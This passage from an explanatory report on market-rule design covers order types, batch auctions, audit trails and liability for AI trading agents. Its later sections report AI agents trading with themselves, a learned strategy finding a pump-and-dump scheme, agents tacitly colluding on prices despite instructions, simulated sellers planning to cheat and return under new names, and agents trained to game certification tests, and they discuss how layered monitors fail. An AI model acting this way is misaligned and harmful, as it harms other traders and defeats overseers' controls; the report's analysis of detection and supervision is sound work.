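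Payments for market data are also worth checking. Exchanges share the revenue from this data partly according to how much they quote, and the formula excludes quotes that lock an earlier one. If the exchanges dropped this exclusion along with the ban, an exchange could earn more by attracting quotes that match a price elsewhere but seldom trade. Brett Redfearn of Panorama Financial Markets Advisory warned the SEC against rewarding active locking in this way.

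### How the locked-market ban led to new complexity

The SEC introduced the ban to stop locked markets, which fees and rebates had encouraged. It also capped the fees, which weakened the incentive to lock markets.

Even with capped fees, traders wanted to wait at the locking price and collect a rebate. Each attempt to meet that demand created a new problem. Price sliding led to Hide Not Slide, which led to a special ranking rule for midpoint orders and then to more exceptions.

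When the SEC proposed the ban in 2004, it noted that fee caps and automatic trading might leave less reason to lock markets, and asked whether the ban was needed. It could have capped the fees first, measured how many locks remained, and then decided whether to ban them. Waiting would have left investors with confusing quotes for longer, at a time when some exchanges still relied on people to trade and update prices. But it might have avoided a whole family of order types.

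The repeal will also add a layer of order types if exchanges respond to crossed markets with new instructions that pause, reprice or cancel orders. A designer can limit this by keeping a list of which order types depend on which rule, so that they can be removed along with the rule.

### Removing order types without changing the rule

An exchange could simplify its order types without waiting for a repeal of the locked-market ban. If it offered only one form of price sliding, nobody could gain an advantage by knowing which instruction to choose.

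The number of order types in a rulebook is a poor measure of how much an exchange has simplified its rules, because traders can attach instructions to each type. Seven order types with ten yes-or-no instructions allow up to 7,168 versions. Removing one instruction halves that number. For a single order type, it cuts the possible pairings of versions from 524,800 to 131,328. The reduction is larger than it looks in a rulebook because the exchange no longer has to test the instruction against everything else.

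Removing an order type that solves a real problem may only move the complexity into traders' own programs. Without price sliding, for example, fast firms would go back to retrying their bids. Officials from NYSE and Cboe, which now owns EDGA and EDGX, said at an SEC roundtable that the ban creates the need for many of these order types. NYSE's representative said it could drop many of them if the ban were lifted.

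### Auctions that ignore microseconds

A designer can also make speed less valuable without changing the order types. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price.

Suppose five orders arrive in one interval of 100 milliseconds:

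| Order | Side | Shares | Limit price | Arrival (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Sell | 400 | $10.01 | 5 |
| Q | Sell | 100 | $10.03 | 12 |
| R | Buy | 300 | $10.02 | 20.000 |
| S | Buy | 300 | $10.05 | 20.001 |
| T | Buy | 200 | $10.03 | 60 |

On an ordinary exchange, R buys 300 shares from P at $10.01 because its order arrived one microsecond before S's. S gets P's last 100 shares and Q's 100, and T gets nothing.

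In a batch auction, the exchange finds the price at which buyers and sellers want to trade the same number of shares. At $10.02, buyers want 800 shares and sellers offer 400. At $10.04, buyers want 300 and sellers offer 500. At $10.03, both sides want to trade 500, so S buys 300 and T buys 200 at that price. R gains nothing by arriving early, and P earns two cents a share more than it would on the ordinary exchange.

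The design also protects people with waiting orders. When news makes a share more valuable, fast traders normally race to buy from sellers who haven't yet raised their prices. In an auction they have to outbid one another, so most of the gain goes to the seller. Being 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival helps only if the news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds of the 100-millisecond interval, which happens 0.1% of the time.

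Budish and colleagues compared a futures contract on the S&P 500 index in Chicago with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, faster trading cut the typical time available to profit from a gap between the two prices from 97 to 7 milliseconds. This changed which traders made the profit, but the profit per contract stayed nearly the same.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measures speed races using London Stock Exchange messages that include failed attempts to trade. Races in large UK stocks happened about once a minute per stock, usually lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and made up about a fifth of trading volume. Eliminating them would cut the cost of trading by an estimated 17%, though this estimate does not come from observing an exchange that adopted auctions.

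Batch auctions make everyone wait, and they change what traders compete over. Large orders may arrive at the last moment, and in the proposed design, orders left over from one auction still rank ahead of new ones at the same price. If only one exchange adopts auctions, it may lose traders to faster rivals. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years but switched to continuous trading in 2020.

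In the United States, Rule 611 is another obstacle. It protects only quotes that are available immediately, so an exchange that held orders for a tenth of a second would have no protected quotes of its own but would still have to respect its rivals'. The SEC says that repealing the rule could give exchanges more room to try other designs, including auctions.

### Smaller ticks and short delays

A smaller tick makes it cheaper to offer a better price, which reduces the value of being first at the old one. Evidence on larger ticks supports this. From 2016 to 2018, the SEC raised the tick from one cent to five for about 1,200 smaller stocks. Rindi and Werner, in *U.S. Tick Size Pilot*, found that spreads widened and more shares waited at the best prices. Yao and Ye (2018), in *Why Trading Speed Matters*, found that high-frequency traders supply a larger share of waiting orders in stocks whose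 tick is large relative to their price. But a tick can be too small, as PrimaryPegPlus showed.

Changes to ticks and rebates can also work against each other. The SEC gives the example of a market maker who, before any rebate, would buy a stock at $10.003 and sell it at $10.007. A rebate lets the market maker bid more and ask for less, but only at prices the tick allows:

| Tick | Rebate and fee | Displayed bid and offer | Buyer pays, including fee |
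|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 0.3 cents | $10.00 and $10.01 | $10.013 |
| 0.5 cents | 0.3 cents | $10.005 and $10.005 | $10.008 |
| 0.5 cents | 0.1 cents | $10.00 and $10.01 | $10.011 |

The second row assumes that the SEC has allowed locked markets. Lowering the rebate then widens the displayed spread again, so the buyer pays more than before the cut, despite the lower fee. Other stocks may behave differently, but a designer who estimated the three changes separately and added up the benefits could be badly wrong.

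Speed bumps are short delays that an exchange adds to incoming orders. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds, which gives the exchange time to update orders pegged to the NBBO before a fast trader can trade against them at an outdated price. In 2016 the SEC decided that a delay this short still counts as immediate under Rule 611.

The effect of a delay depends on which orders are exempt from it. TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds in 2015 but exempted certain post-only orders. This gave fast traders a new advantage, because they could cancel their waiting orders there when they saw a large trade begin elsewhere. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf (2017), in *The Value of a Millisecond*, found that this helped those traders while raising trading costs across the Canadian market.

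### Precise rules and general clauses

All the remedies so far replace one precise rule with another, which traders can also search for loopholes. A general clause instead forbids a kind of conduct without listing every example. The choice between Rule 611, which is a precise rule, and the more general duty of best execution illustrates the difference.

Rule 611 has an exception for fast-changing prices, which lets a venue trade at any price that would have been acceptable at some point in the previous second. Suppose the best offer was $10.02 half a second ago and is now $10.01. A dealer can still sell to a customer at $10.02 without breaking the rule. A second was a sensible allowance in 2005, but it is now long enough for a computer to choose the most profitable of many recent prices.

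The duty of best execution has no such gap. The SEC said when it adopted the exception that brokers could not use it to ignore a better quote that experience showed they could probably reach. What the duty requires depends on the price, speed and size of the trade and the difficulty of reaching each market. This prevents traders from finding a loophole just by comparing numbers, but it also prevents honest brokers from calculating in advance exactly what they must do.

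The industry's response to the repeal shows how much firms dislike that uncertainty. In *The Trade-Through Rule and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, welcomed the effort to reduce complexity, but it also wants the SEC and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to publish a best-execution framework before the repeal takes effect. If that framework contains enough exact tests, brokers will have new precise rules to optimise against.

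Best execution protects a broker's customer, while Rule 611 also protects other traders whose better-priced orders are waiting on another exchange. Those traders would have no claim under best execution if the broker traded elsewhere. Replacing a rule with a standard can therefore remove someone's protection even when the standard looks broader.

Tax law offers a more exact model for a general clause. Under a 2010 US statute, where the "economic substance" doctrine applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax saving, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose besides that saving. A power market operator could similarly test whether a bid would make sense without the make-whole payment. JPMorgan's bids would have failed this test because they lost money at market prices, while a Hide Not Slide order would have passed because its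 owner really wanted to buy the shares. A clause about uneconomic trades doesn't cover queue-jumping, so the designer would need a separate rule for that.

A general clause is also slow to enforce. In JPMorgan's case, changes to the tariffs closed loopholes long before the final settlement. Rule designers should have both tools, because a precise repair can stop an exploit within days and a general clause lets a regulator recover money from those who used the exploit before the repair. Designers should also publish worked examples of what the clause covers and answer questions from traders before those traders act.

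The tax statute also gives taxpayers a reason to disclose. The penalty for a transaction without economic substance is 20% of the unpaid tax if the taxpayer disclosed the relevant facts, and 40% if they didn't. A market operator could copy this by setting lower penalties for traders who reported an unusual strategy before using it.

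## Detecting exploits in use and deciding who answers for them

Lower penalties give traders a reason to disclose a strategy only if someone might otherwise notice it. Tests before launch will also miss some exploits. Most market surveillance targets known violations such as spoofing, so an exploit that breaks no rule may not trigger an alert.

### What an exploit looks like in trading records

Suppose the hypothetical exchange opened with its time-stamp loophole in place. An analyst who knew nothing about the loophole could still find it by looking for profit concentrated in one kind of order. Here are invented figures for one firm:

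| Kind of order | Share of volume | Share of profit | Profit share divided by volume share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain limit order | 50% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Post-only order | 40% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Order enlarged after posting | 10% | 60% | 6.0 |

An exchange usually can't see a firm's profits, because the firm may hedge its trades elsewhere. But the exchange can measure how prices move just after each trade, as UBS did when it scored its subscribers.

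A high ratio isn't proof, since some order types are supposed to earn more. The analyst should next compare similar traders. If two market makers trade the same stocks at the same speed, but only the one that never enlarges its orders keeps losing its place in the queue, speed doesn't explain the difference. Complaints can provide the same clue, especially those from traders who, like Haim Bodek, suspect a bug in their own code.

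Comparing each day's trades with a formal specification would catch software faults and breaches of the rulebook. It would miss any loophole that the specification shares with the rulebook, so the exchange also needs a second kind of check.

False alarms limit all of these methods. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested surveillance and order controls in a simulated market, and one learned detector flagged 15% of a large, legitimate market maker's sessions. Suppose an exchange checks 1,000 daily records, five of which contain a real exploit, and the detector finds all five but wrongly flags 15% of the rest. Staff would have to review about 154 alerts, of which only about 3% would be real.

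### Who looks, and what insiders add

An exchange knows its own order types best, but it also earns fees from the firms that exploit them. Regulators have less reason to ignore exploits and can see several markets at once, but they know less about each exchange's software.

Whistleblowers can explain why a feature exists and who knew about it, which trading data can't show. The SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. But a lawful exploit leads to no penalty and so no award, so an exchange has good reason to offer its own bounty.

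Learning agents may also reduce what insiders can reveal. If nobody at a firm understands why its agent makes money, no employee can report the reason. An investigator would then depend on the agent's training records and order logs, if the firm kept them.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is the main US tool for following orders across markets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the earlier "blue sheets", questionnaires that regulators sent to brokers on blue paper for decades. An electronic version is still in use, but it covers only completed trades, so it can't show the cancelled orders that are essential evidence of spoofing.

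The SEC proposed the CAT in 2010. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the system together. They reported that it was complete in July 2024.

Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. A central processor links these reports into one history. If a broker splits a pension fund's order between the EDGX exchange and a dark pool, regulators can follow both parts. A customer code also lets them link one customer's trades across different brokers.

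The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) could expose strategies that no single exchange can see. In the earlier EDGX example, a fast trader bought the last shares at $8.00 on another exchange and sent EDGX a sweep order at the same time. The CAT can show that the same customer did both.

Its data arrives with a delay, though. Firms have until 8 a.m. the day after a trade to report it, and regulators get the raw data a day later. The corrected and linked version can take six days.

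The records also have gaps that matter for finding exploits:

- A firm can set an instruction once for its whole connection to an exchange, so individual orders don't mention it. Since January 2026, the firm sending the order hasn't had to report these settings, although whoever receives it still must. Some industry groups argue that the settings don't belong in the CAT at all. Without them, an analyst might see two apparently identical orders and not know why one traded first.
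- Since January 2026, the CAT no longer has to collect customers' names or addresses. Regulators have to request them separately. A foreign customer may also have several codes, which makes the full strategy harder to find.
- The operators may delete data after three years. If the CAT had existed in 2009 with the same limit, its operators could have deleted the records of Hide Not Slide's launch years before the SEC announced the 2015 settlement.

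Cost explains many of the cuts. The CAT handled 154 trillion events in 2024, compared with the roughly 14.6 trillion records a year projected in its 2016 plan. The SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. After several rounds of savings, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

### The SEC's plan to take over the audit trail

On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 613 and taking over the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) itself. A new Rule 17a-26 would require exchanges and brokers to send largely the same information directly to the SEC or a company it chose (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*). Congress, rather than the industry, would pay for the system.

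The plan is meant to save more than $100 million a year. That would be nearly two thirds of the 2026 budget, so the figure may include savings the industry has already made.

Supporters argue that one accountable owner would control costs better than a committee of exchanges. Many firms also want to stop paying. SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq, Cboe and MEMX supported public funding when the SEC asked for views in April, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The American Securities Association, which has led industry opposition to the CAT's data collection, welcomed the proposal but called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information."

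Public funding would remove a conflict between the exchanges' budgets and their duty to monitor trading, but it would make the system depend on annual decisions by Congress. Nasdaq and Cboe want all exchanges to have equal access to the data. If the exchanges lost access, the people who understand the order types best would no longer see how traders combine them across markets.

FINRA (2026) told the SEC that a consolidated audit trail is essential to market oversight. A FINRA subsidiary runs the trail's central processor, so FINRA has a commercial interest in the system as well as long experience using it.

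The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks accurate to within 50 milliseconds. That accuracy is enough to reconstruct an ordinary sequence of orders, but the speed races measured on the London Stock Exchange lasted only 5 to 10 microseconds. An investigator would need the exchange's own time stamps to find out which of two rivals won such a race. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, and the SEC has given no date for a final rule.

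### Months to change a rule

When an exchange finds an exploit, it usually has to file a new rule to close it. The SEC has 45 days from publication, which it can extend to 90, to approve the change, reject it or open proceedings. If it opens proceedings, the process can take up to 240 days. An exploit earning $20,000 per trading day would make about $620,000 in 45 days, $1.2 million in 90 days and $3.3 million in 240 days.

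The exchange also needs time to understand the problem and draft the repair. An agent can change its strategy in the meantime, and may look for a loophole in the proposed repair as soon as the SEC publishes it.

Faster tools exist, but most of them suit a different kind of problem:

| Tool | How fast it works | Why it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic pause in one stock | Seconds | Only a sharp price move triggers it |
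| Cancelling clearly erroneous trades | Usually the same day | The trade must be far from the normal price |
| SEC suspension of trading in a stock | Immediately, for up to 10 business days | It stops honest traders too |
| SEC emergency order | Immediately, for up to 10 business days, or 30 calendar days if extended | It requires a major market disturbance |
| Immediately effective filing | At once for fees, usually after 30 days for uncontroversial rule changes | The SEC can suspend the change within 60 days |

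Queue-jumping exploits don't cause crashes, and they produce trades at ordinary prices. So halts and emergency powers would do little against Hide Not Slide, even if the SEC wanted to stop it.

Fees are a more promising quick tool. In May 2026, EDGX used an immediately effective filing to charge members for old CAT costs (Federal Register, *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe EDGX Exchange, Inc.; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness*, 2026). An exchange could use the same procedure to make an exploit unprofitable while it prepared a permanent repair. In the toy market, jumping the queue with an enlarged order earned $11 after message costs, so a $12 fee per enlargement would remove the profit. The fee would have to be reasonable and apply to everyone, and it would temporarily penalise traders who enlarged orders for good reasons.

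A better solution is to prepare a fallback before launch. For every unusual instruction, the rulebook could specify a simpler one that the exchange may substitute for a limited period after finding a fault. For example, an enlarged order would get a new time stamp. The SEC would have already approved the fallback, so the exchange could use it within minutes.

The text should also say who may use this power, what evidence they need and when the power expires. Otherwise staff may improvise, as Direct Edge did when it took over members' positions after a systems incident.

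### Intent when no person planned the strategy

Honest market makers routinely cancel orders, so a cancelled order alone doesn't prove manipulation. US law often relies on the trader's intent. The ban on spoofing in futures markets covers bids and offers that a trader intends to cancel before they are filled. Section 10(b), the main ban on securities fraud, requires intent or, in most courts, recklessness, which roughly means ignoring an obvious danger.

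Some laws do not require proof of intent. Negligence was enough for the disclosure charge against UBS under section 17(a)(2). In the EU and the UK, regulators can find manipulation if orders gave a misleading signal, without proving that the trader meant to mislead anyone. Criminal charges generally require more.

Intent is much harder to prove when a program has learned its own strategy. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm discovered a pump-and-dump scheme in a simulated market. The algorithm repeatedly selected and varied the best-performing strategies, and the scheme it found profited from the reactions of trend followers. A firm that deployed such a program might truthfully say that it had only instructed the program to make a profit.

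Language-model agents can also produce suspicious trades by accident. Nandi and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 legitimate trading tasks in 1,680 simulated sessions. Every conduct alert involved an agent trading with its own waiting order. People sometimes do this deliberately to create a false impression of activity, but these agents had been told only to make a market. Without controls, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. A one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced that to 2 of 30.

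A firm's knowledge can change even if its agent's behaviour doesn't. Suppose an agent spoofs on Monday, compliance staff see the alert on Wednesday, and the firm restarts the agent unchanged on Friday. It would be hard to show that anyone intended Monday's spoofing, but the firm can't claim ignorance on Friday. If liability depends only on knowledge, though, firms have a reason not to monitor their agents.

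An agent's written reasoning can help establish intent, as it did with the simulated sellers who revealed plans to cheat, but it records only what the agent wrote and doesn't show what its owner knew. Even clear intent may not be enough to hold someone responsible for a rule exploit. For example, a trader who openly uses the time-stamp loophole intends to jump the queue but deceives nobody.

### Supervision, strict liability or repayment

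Rule designers could require the firm that deploys an agent to supervise it. US brokers that give traders access to an exchange already have to set controls on orders, and FINRA requires them to supervise their staff and trading systems. For AI agents, supervision could include testing them before use, investigating unexplained profits, and retesting after each change to the model or the market's rules.

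Supervising an agent has to involve more than giving it good instructions. Chen and colleagues cite research in which language-model agents tacitly colluded in pricing games even when told not to. The strongest objection to basing liability on supervision is that victims get no compensation when a careful firm's agent causes harm that no reasonable test would have revealed.

Strict liability would make the firm pay for harm no matter how careful it had been. This would give it a reason to run every test that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If a $100,000 test cuts the chance of a $10 million loss from 5% to 2%, it reduces expected harm by $300,000. A strictly liable firm would run the test even if no regulator had thought to require it.

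In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) point out that few legal systems hold people responsible for actions they could neither foresee nor control. Even strict product liability has exceptions for unforeseeable events. The case against strict liability is stronger for rule exploits, because the agent may have done exactly what an approved rule allowed. Strict liability would make the trading firm pay for the exchange's drafting mistake and give the exchange less reason to write better rules.

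The remaining option is repayment without fault, in which the firm returns its profit but pays no penalty. Section 16(b) of the Exchange Act already requires company insiders to give up any profit from buying and selling their company's shares within six months, whatever their intentions. California's grid operator likewise recovered overpayments from JPMorgan and other sellers.

The strongest objection is that traders could no longer rely on published rules, because somebody might later decide that a permitted profit was an exploit. Profits from a better place in the queue are also hard to separate from other trading profits. And repayment alone is a weak deterrent. If regulators find one exploit in four and each earns $1 million, a firm keeps an average of $750,000 per exploit.

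A combination would avoid the worst of these problems. Firms would have a duty to supervise their agents from the start and would face penalties for neglect. When an exchange found an exploit, it would publish a notice, and firms would have to return any profits they made from the exploit after that. They would keep earlier profits unless they had broken a rule. An exchange that ignored a credible report of an exploit should also return the fees it earned from the exploit after receiving the report.

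The notice would show other traders where to find the exploit, so it should come with the fallback rule. But victims would recover nothing for the period before anyone detected the exploit.

Hadfield and Koh also discuss making the agent a legal person, like a corporation, with its own assets that a court could seize. This works only if the agent holds enough money to pay for the harm it causes. Otherwise, its owner could keep the profits elsewhere and abandon the agent when it lost a case, much as Avraham Eisenberg left the losing Mango account with a debt it couldn't pay.

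### What regulators have said

US, UK and EU regulators have mostly applied their existing rules to AI agents and held the firms that use them responsible. In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned brokers about agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or pursue badly designed rewards. It also noted that an agent's many steps of reasoning can make a decision hard to trace.

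In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It also warned that models could manipulate markets without their human managers intending or knowing about it. But the UK's Financial Conduct Authority said in September 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI.

The EU's AI Act puts the strictest requirements on uses it classes as high-risk. In finance these include credit scoring and pricing life and health insurance, but not trading. Trading agents fall mainly under older EU rules, which require firms to test their algorithms and be able to cancel all their orders at once.

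These positions give firms a clear reason to supervise their agents, but they leave open who should pay when a well-supervised agent profits from an exchange's mistake.

### Controls before an agent can trade

Regulators could require agents to pass a test before trading. Hadfield and Koh compare this to occupational licensing. FINRA already requires the people who design brokers' trading algorithms to register and pass an exam, but there is no such exam for the algorithm itself.

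A certificate describes one version of an agent under one set of rules. Kurshan and colleagues argue that one-time validation doesn't suit systems that keep learning. A certificate can also become outdated when an exchange amends its rulebook, because the new rules may give a previously harmless agent something to exploit. Firms could also train agents to do well on the test, as banks have tended to game financial stress tests. A useful certificate would therefore cover the agent's controls as well as its behaviour, expire after major changes, and be based partly on tests the firm hadn't seen.

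Registration would be less demanding. Every order would carry a code for the agent that sent it, linked to a firm that answers for that agent. The US already has a similar system for large traders, including anyone who trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million worth in a day. The SEC assigns each of them an identification number, which they must give to their brokers. EU transaction reports also identify the algorithm behind a trading decision.

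Adding agent codes to the CAT would help investigators compare one agent's behaviour across firms. The code should also change with each major version of the model, so they can see whether an update started the problem. Registration can't prevent an exploit, and a banned agent might return under another name, as many of the simulated sellers planned to do. The record should therefore follow the accountable firm as well as the agent.

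Rate limits protect an exchange's systems and can slow down a search for exploits. If a learning agent needs 100,000 random attempts and an exchange allows 1,000 a day, the search takes 100 trading days. But an agent that has read the rulebook may need only a few tests, and JPMorgan earned millions with a small number of bids, so rate limits don't keep a faulty payment formula from being exploited.

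Checks on individual orders can prevent specific harms. In Nandi and colleagues' experiment, automatic controls rejected any order that would trade with the agent's own waiting order, and the alerts stopped. But the controls also reduced Sonnet's completed market-making trades by about 15%. Most of the rejections came from a limit on how many price levels the agent could use, not from the block on trading with itself. A designer should measure each control separately, because a set of controls that appears to work may include one that reduces trading and does little good.

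The same experiment shows why a surveillance report with no alerts can mislead. The controls blocked the only behaviour that had triggered alerts, so that behaviour was guaranteed to produce none, and their absence gave no information about other kinds of misconduct.

Kurshan and colleagues propose supervising AI systems with other software, some of it also agentic, in four layers:

| Layer | What it could see | What it could do |
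|---|---|---|
| Monitor beside each agent | One agent's inputs and orders | Stop it within milliseconds |
| Firm's system | Patterns across all the firm's agents | Restrict or shut down several agents |
| Regulator's system | Anonymised data from many firms | Flag coordinated behaviour and require new controls |
| Independent auditor's system | Logs and evidence from the other layers | Check whether the controls work |

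The firm's layer could detect several agents that together create a false impression of demand, even if each looks harmless alone. The regulator's layer could do the same across firms. Kurshan and colleagues illustrate this with spoofing, but they haven't tested the full system, so its error rate and cost are unknown.

Several layers may also miss the same problem. Chen and colleagues note that models built from common components can produce similar outcomes wherever people use them. If the trading agent and all its supervisors run on the same language model, they may misinterpret a rule in the same way. At least one layer should use a different method, such as a formal specification or the simple comparison of profit and volume.

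Another problem is that the regulator's anonymised data could reveal an exploit without identifying who should stop using it or repay the money. Registration codes could solve this if the regulator could match them to firms once it had evidence of harm. Software could reasonably be allowed to pause an agent for a few minutes, since waiting for a person might be too slow. But with false alarm rates like those in the simulation, a person should still decide whether to extend the pause, demand repayment or impose a penalty.
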